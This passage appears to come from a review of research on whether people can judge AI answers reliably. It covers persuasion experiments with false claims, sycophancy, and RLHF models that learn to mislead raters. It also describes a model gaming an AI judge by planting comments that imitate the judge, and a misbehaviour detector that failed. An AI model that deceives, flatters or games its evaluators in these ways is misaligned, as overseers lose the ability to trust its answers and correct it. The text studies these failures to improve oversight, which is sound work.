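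Maynard concedes that vigilance is partly learned, and the feedback results of Jones and colleagues support this. But their participants had less to learn than most users, because their chatbot was always wrong and they only needed to become more suspicious. When a chatbot is wrong a tenth of the time, suspicion alone helps as little as it does in detecting lies, and the user has to know something about the subject.

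### Familiar ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus considers five habits that people use to judge unfamiliar websites and concludes that they mostly fit chatbots badly. Some of these habits might still be more useful than an impression of the writing.

Readers trust established authorities, but Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one because it has a model of how people write and no model of the world. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it found them in legal databases, which it could not search. The example shows that a chatbot's assurances can be worthless, but not that chatbots are unreliable in general. The model confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and many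 systems can now search for sources and quote them.

Readers also trust people who write like experts, but a chatbot can write like an expert without having the knowledge. Rejecting implausible claims still works. Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that this is wrong, because the names don't match. But Magnus warns against accepting a chatbot's claim just because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot does not reliably mark its guesses as guesses.

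People also tend to test a source on things they know and then trust it on the rest. This makes sense with a person, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where their own does. It may mislead them with a chatbot, because facts that many people know also appear often in its training text. The chatbot is therefore probably more accurate on questions users can check than on those they can't.

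Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking a second chatbot adds little, and that someone who will consult traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. The second point seems too strong, because a chatbot can find in seconds a source that its user could check in a minute but would need an hour to find.

### What deference gains and loses

A person who follows an AI that is right more often than they are is not being irrational. Kubsch holds that a reader who accepts a claim, even a false one, is well calibrated if nothing the reader knows gives reason to doubt it. Deferring to the AI is often the best policy for somebody who only wants an answer. But a judge who always agrees with the AI gives its developer no information about which answers are wrong.

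In Recchia's second study, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and people working without it answered 73% correctly. Suppose that one of these people judges 400 of GPT-4's answers, answering each question before seeing GPT-4's answer, and that the person's errors are independent of GPT-4's. Suppose that a second person accepts all of GPT-4's answers.

| | Objections to the 300 right answers | Objections to the 100 wrong answers |
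|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 81 | 73 |
| Deferring judge | 0 | 0 |

The deferring judge scores 75% and the independent judge 73%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would hire the deferring judge, even though only the independent judge's verdicts help identify GPT-4's errors. The chance that GPT-4 is wrong rises from 25% to 47% when the independent judge objects and falls to 11% when that judge agrees. The deferring judge's approval leaves it at 25%, so training a model on that approval would reward right and wrong answers equally.

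The usefulness of an independent judgment is limited by the judge's own ability. Participants in Recchia's first study were right 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot, so an objection from one of them would raise the chance that the chatbot was wrong from 25% to only 29%. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because questions that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

Developers can combine the two approaches by deferring to the AI only where it is likely to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right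 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on only 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Jain and colleagues then gave people help from the fact-checker on the 280 sentences. When people saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they became more accurate without adopting its mistakes, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help did harm. Kubsch objects to building safeguards into an interface because they disappear when the user leaves it.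 This objection matters for students and the public, but less for paid raters, because the developer controls what they see.

The method still leaves many errors unexamined. The figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes. Around 125 of these were on sentences that no person would review, because the fact-checker's confidence was above the cut-off.

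## Experiments in which AI persuades people of true and false claims

In most of those experiments, the chatbot's mistakes were accidental. Other researchers have instructed AI systems to change people's minds, regardless of which side is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared such systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

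In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers, the 87 crowd workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising company, and elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

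| Persuaders | Number | Change in listeners' agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

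The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With both limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

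In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI also outperformed canvassers here, raising the average donation by about 21 pence compared with their 7 pence or so.

### Why more claims persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than humans because it could put more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when limited to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for AI over humans.

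Thirteen averages are weak evidence of a cause, but an earlier set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the instruction only to be persuasive, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point.

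People were responding to what looked like reasons, as Mercier would expect. But the claims became less accurate as they became more numerous. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The more persuasive conversations therefore contained at least nine false claims on average, compared with about two in the others.

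The same trade-off appeared when the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness. They trained a model to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and had the AI send the one predicted to change it most. For two open models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. False claims apparently worked about as well as true ones, so a persuader that had run out of true claims could continue with false ones.

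The number of claims a person makes for a position is a reasonable cue to whether it is true. Somebody who can list a dozen relevant facts has usually studied the subject, and true positions are easier to support with facts. But if an AI can produce a long list for any position, the length of the list is no better evidence of truth than the AI's fluency.

A long list of claims is also harder to check. In a 14-minute conversation with 37 claims, a person has about 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read it and write a reply.

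### Whether listeners notice false claims

After the conversations in the 2026 experiments, listeners rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". Comparing these ratings with automated fact-checks comes close to a direct test of vigilance. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the sense of having been lied to. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

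For comparison, Hartwig and Bond put the correlation between actual and perceived lying among people at 0.21. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because a persuader who sincerely believes a false claim is not lying and may show no sign of deceit. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would also have lowered the 0.05 figure. Still, it should have been much higher if listeners had been detecting many of the false claims.

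People may be better at noticing when a claim fails to support the conclusion, whether or not the claim is true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 Americans. Participants rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

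A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly protected.

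Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning the explanation could be true and the verdict still false. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less than valid ones. The researchers found no clear difference for true headlines. This is some evidence that coherence checking still works on AI-written arguments when people cannot tell whether the premises are true.

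The experiment used only 28 headlines, and its explanations came from GPT-3, which is much weaker than current models. The trivia results deserve less weight than the headline results. In one of the paper's examples, "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true and an explanation that the box is orange is labeled deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

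If people respond to reasons, an AI should be able to persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones, because more good evidence supports the true ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the encouraging result that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But they only tested the AI when it argued for the side the evidence supported.

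In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, one used the standard version, and one used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

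| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 4.8 | 11.2 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about equally persuasive when arguing for the theories and against them. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change people's belief by 40 points or more (16% of people compared with 8%, with safeguards removed). But people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the misleading AI was better.

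The instruction to be accurate weakened the case for conspiracy theories in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory. It often began by defending the theory but argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 67% less persuasive than the standard version. The case against the theories stayed almost as persuasive as before, so truth has an advantage when the speaker has to be accurate. Listeners had believed the unrestricted AI just as readily on either side, so this advantage did not come from their spotting falsehoods.

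Accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. The AI could stress suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them, a tactic psychologists call paltering. A judge who checked each claim separately would find little wrong with such an argument.

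The new beliefs were easy to reverse. Participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them and then talked to another AI that rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. However, the correction came immediately, from a system with access to the whole earlier conversation and its hidden instructions. People supervising an AI seldom have a second system that can already identify the false claims.

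The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so they had few firm beliefs to check the arguments against. The results are therefore weak evidence about how easily an AI could persuade people of something they were confident was false.

### Persuading people who are paid to be right

People can change their attitude to a policy without making an error. Someone who hears relevant facts for the first time has good reason to change their view, and 81% of the AI's claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. Fact-checking also cannot establish that a person should rate their agreement with a housing reform at 50 rather than 60. The results show that an AI can move people towards whichever side it argues for, which is worrying if that side is wrong, but they do not show how often people ended up mistaken.

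The listeners also had little reason to be careful. The researchers paid them for taking part, whatever they concluded, so changing a rating by ten points had no consequences for them. People paid to judge correctly might check more claims and be harder to persuade.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and earned more money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned more by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

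| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |

Payment did not stop Claude from misleading people, and Claude did so more effectively than the human persuaders. Its advice was right about as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Quiz takers who talked to Claude got about 69% right overall, compared with 70% for those who worked alone.

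But they did become more careful. Claude's ability to mislead them fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its ability to persuade them of right answers showed no clear decline. People who confidently kept the right answer when Claude argued against it agreed with Claude less often afterwards, with their rate of agreement dropping from 73% to 61%. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

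This is better evidence of working vigilance than anything in the policy experiments, and the vigilance did not depend on having answers marked after each question. It relied on the quiz takers' own knowledge, however, so they would have had fewer chances to notice the AI's false claims on questions beyond their ability.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by using words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". In the 2026 experiments, however, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. The number of claims an AI makes is the better-supported explanation, at least for political arguments.

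### Labels and warnings

One proposed defence is to label AI-written text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some readers were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label did not significantly change this increase or how accurate readers thought the message was.

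Other experiments have found that labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, describes one where people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially if the alternative was a human expert. The wording of the label may matter, since "expert AI model" implies that the source is competent but gives no information about its motives.

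A warning about motives seems to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that such systems may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half. Adding to the warning which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference.

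The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, which suggests that they applied it to that particular conversation. But the experiments do not show whether it made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They may have resisted everything the AI wrote, true or false. Suspicion can also weaken accurate corrections. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that brief messages suggesting ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs.

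### Persuasion in everyday use

Much of a conversation's effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Outside experiments, people also seldom ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some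 of them then had one conversation with another chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. These results fit Mercier's view that mass persuasion mostly fails.

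The effect was small partly because 40% of the users never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Among the users whom the arguments reached, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. When the chatbot raised the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably also explains part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the open conversation, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last day. This is still well below 0.36, and this group may have differed from the others in other ways.

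Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it, but their trust in it did not fall. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but more of them would probably notice.

A chatbot may also have little effect when it has not been instructed to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, detected no change in voters' attitudes when models discussed policy without instructions to steer the conversation.

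These results are reassuring about ordinary users, who can change the subject or ignore a passing remark, but less so about people whose job is to judge an AI's arguments. These judges have to read the whole argument, as in the open conversation, and usually give a verdict right away, before its influence can fade.

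## Models trained on human approval

The AI persuaders in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without such instructions, because it rewards any answer raters approve of, including those they approve by mistake.

### How approval becomes a reward

In RLHF, people usually compare pairs of answers to the same request. Because asking them about every answer would cost too much, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

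The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, chosen so that the difference between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer gets a reward about 0.41 higher than the right one.

Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, training that works perfectly multiplies the original odds of giving answer A instead of B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If raters prefer the confident wrong answer 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of that answer rise about 58-fold. A model that used to give each answer half the time will now give the wrong one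 98% of the time.

Random slips by raters do much less harm than errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer. A rater who sometimes clicks on the wrong answer by accident does so whichever answer is better, which shrinks the difference in reward but does not reverse it.

Levine's theory of lying starts from the speaker's motives, but training on human approval doesn't require the model to have any. It makes approved answers more frequent whether or not anything in the model represents them as false. A judge who looks for signs of deceit may therefore find none, just as they may find none in a person who is sincerely mistaken.

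### How selection favours the judge's errors

A simple formula shows how far approval can overstate quality. Suppose an answer's approval score $S$ is its true quality $Q$ plus the judge's error $E$. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $S$ is

$$E[Q\mid S]=S\times\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of quality and error. A high-scoring answer is usually both better than average and lucky with the judge, and the formula divides the score between the two.

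If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the expected quality is only 0.8. In the first case, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will on average score about 3.5 and have a quality of about 1.8.

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, choosing a higher-scoring answer always helps, though less than the score suggests. This changes if the judge occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the rest, perhaps because something in them badly confuses the judge.

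| Approval score | Expected quality with normal errors | Expected quality when 1% of answers have much larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

In the last column, about 91% of the answers that score 6 come from the 1% of answers that confuse the judge. The extra variance alone does not explain the drop, since a normally distributed error with the same overall variance would give an expected quality of 2.0 at that score. A developer who tested the judge on ordinary answers would find it nearly as good as the judge in the middle column.

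The formula describes a choice among existing answers. Training also makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common and then selects among those. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

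*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with human judges. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

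The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other used a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests.

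Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. Correctness barely changed.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
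| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on its programs after training.

Training had removed some of the signs that helped evaluators spot wrong answers. The original reading model might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, and evaluators noticed. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so checking them for coherence mostly failed. Both models invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly, for example by making up quotations with figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing.

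The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure than the original model's, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but evaluators caught the error in the original model's program more easily.

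Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. When other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs, the detector identified those programs almost perfectly. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. This fits the idea that a model can mislead without intending to, though the failure of one detector is not enough to establish it.

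### A dispute over the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for these experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, they argue that much of the effect may come from flaws in the training. The program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories at all. The model answering the questions could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

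When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the reading model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again while keeping the newer model, accuracy hardly improved but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern evidently depended on more than the missing text.

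Wen's team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, because raters in a hurry cannot check a long text either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll objected that the paper never mentions this. They accepted that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubted that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

The critics did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the programming reward at least depended on running the program.

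The human verdicts are still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but weaker evidence that a developer who avoided these flaws would get the same result. Neither team tested the case closest to scalable oversight, in which the model has read the whole story and the reward model has not.

### Agreement as a sign of goodwill

Listeners want an informant who means well, and they may take warmth and agreement as signs of good intentions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with users or flattering them when it should not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants'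 accuracy fell by up to 27%.

The assistants also gave way when a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Even if it had also admitted every real mistake, an admission would have multiplied the odds that its answer was wrong by only about 1.02. A person's admission of error is usually strong evidence because it is embarrassing to make.

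To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. Raters favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that agreed with the user's views. Agreement was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

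Optimising Claude 2 for approval increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. In another test, Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each of a set of popular misconceptions, then chose the reply that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. With a selector that always preferred truthful replies, the figure would have been about 25%.

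Newer work suggests raters favor agreement less strongly than this account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons made by people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

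The sets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality and relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the error by choosing different raters or instructions. Replacing people with an AI judge does not automatically help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges and found that inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played these values down.

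Users seem to rate sycophantic advice about their own behaviour highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either took their side or did not. When the model took their side, people became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more. In the 2025 version of the paper, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality.

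People who seem to prefer agreement may mostly dislike being contradicted. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. In two studies with about 400 people, users discussed policies with the model or asked it for feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. A developer who followed these ratings would reject the most accurate version but gain little by making the model more sycophantic.

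People who can compare versions of an AI directly may still prefer the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

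Developers could avoid some of this bias by having someone other than the user rate the answers. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare a truthful correction with a persuasive defence of somebody else's misconception. The workers mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no feelings to protect, so their mistakes probably came from a lack of knowledge, which is harder for developers to fix by choosing different raters.

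### Training against an AI judge

To watch judge hacking develop, researchers need thousands of verdicts and a way to know which are wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got both by using an AI judge and mathematics problems with known answers. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model replaces the human raters. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to convince a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solutions were right. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the reward did not depend on the known answers.

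The model's accuracy rose at first, peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became steadily less informative about whether a solution was right. Long-tailed errors would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not measure whether the judge's errors were long-tailed.

The model had learned to write comments in its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Showing the judge two solutions at once, as RLHF usually does with people, made the hacking faster.

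Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, using the same model, and rewarded it more the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

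The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise won by writing at length, a form of judge hacking that is a problem for debate itself. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

### From AI judges to human ones

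The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a weaker judge without being told to, and that approval can rise while accuracy falls. Both results concern the training process, so they give reason to expect similar results from human judges if their errors are regular and large enough. The experiment cannot show which human errors meet that condition. A person reading a solution would probably notice a comment written to look like the judge's own opinion, but might overlook a subtle gap in the reasoning that an AI judge would catch.

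The judge and the model it judged also came from the same family and had similar training, so they may have shared blind spots that people do not have. A final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, but many of the answers that people rate are partly matters of opinion. Researchers could test whether people would be fooled by the same solutions by showing them solutions from different stages of training and asking which are right.

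Human raters, unlike the fixed judge, can also learn from experience. A rater who had seen the same trick in a hundred solutions would probably start to distrust it. But in RLHF, the model trains against the reward model, which keeps predicting the raters' old choices until the developer retrains it on new ones. Until then, the model can keep receiving rewards for a trick that the raters would no longer accept.

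## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Kenton and colleagues kept their model accurate for longer by rewarding a critic for arguing against it. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which sought a way to supervise answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find.

### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to defend

Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which two AI agents choose their own answers and take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information, and training rewards each agent only for winning. Irving and colleagues say experiments must test in each setting whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

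"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to remember the passport, but does have to recognise that a late passport rules out Bali and that an express service removes the objection.

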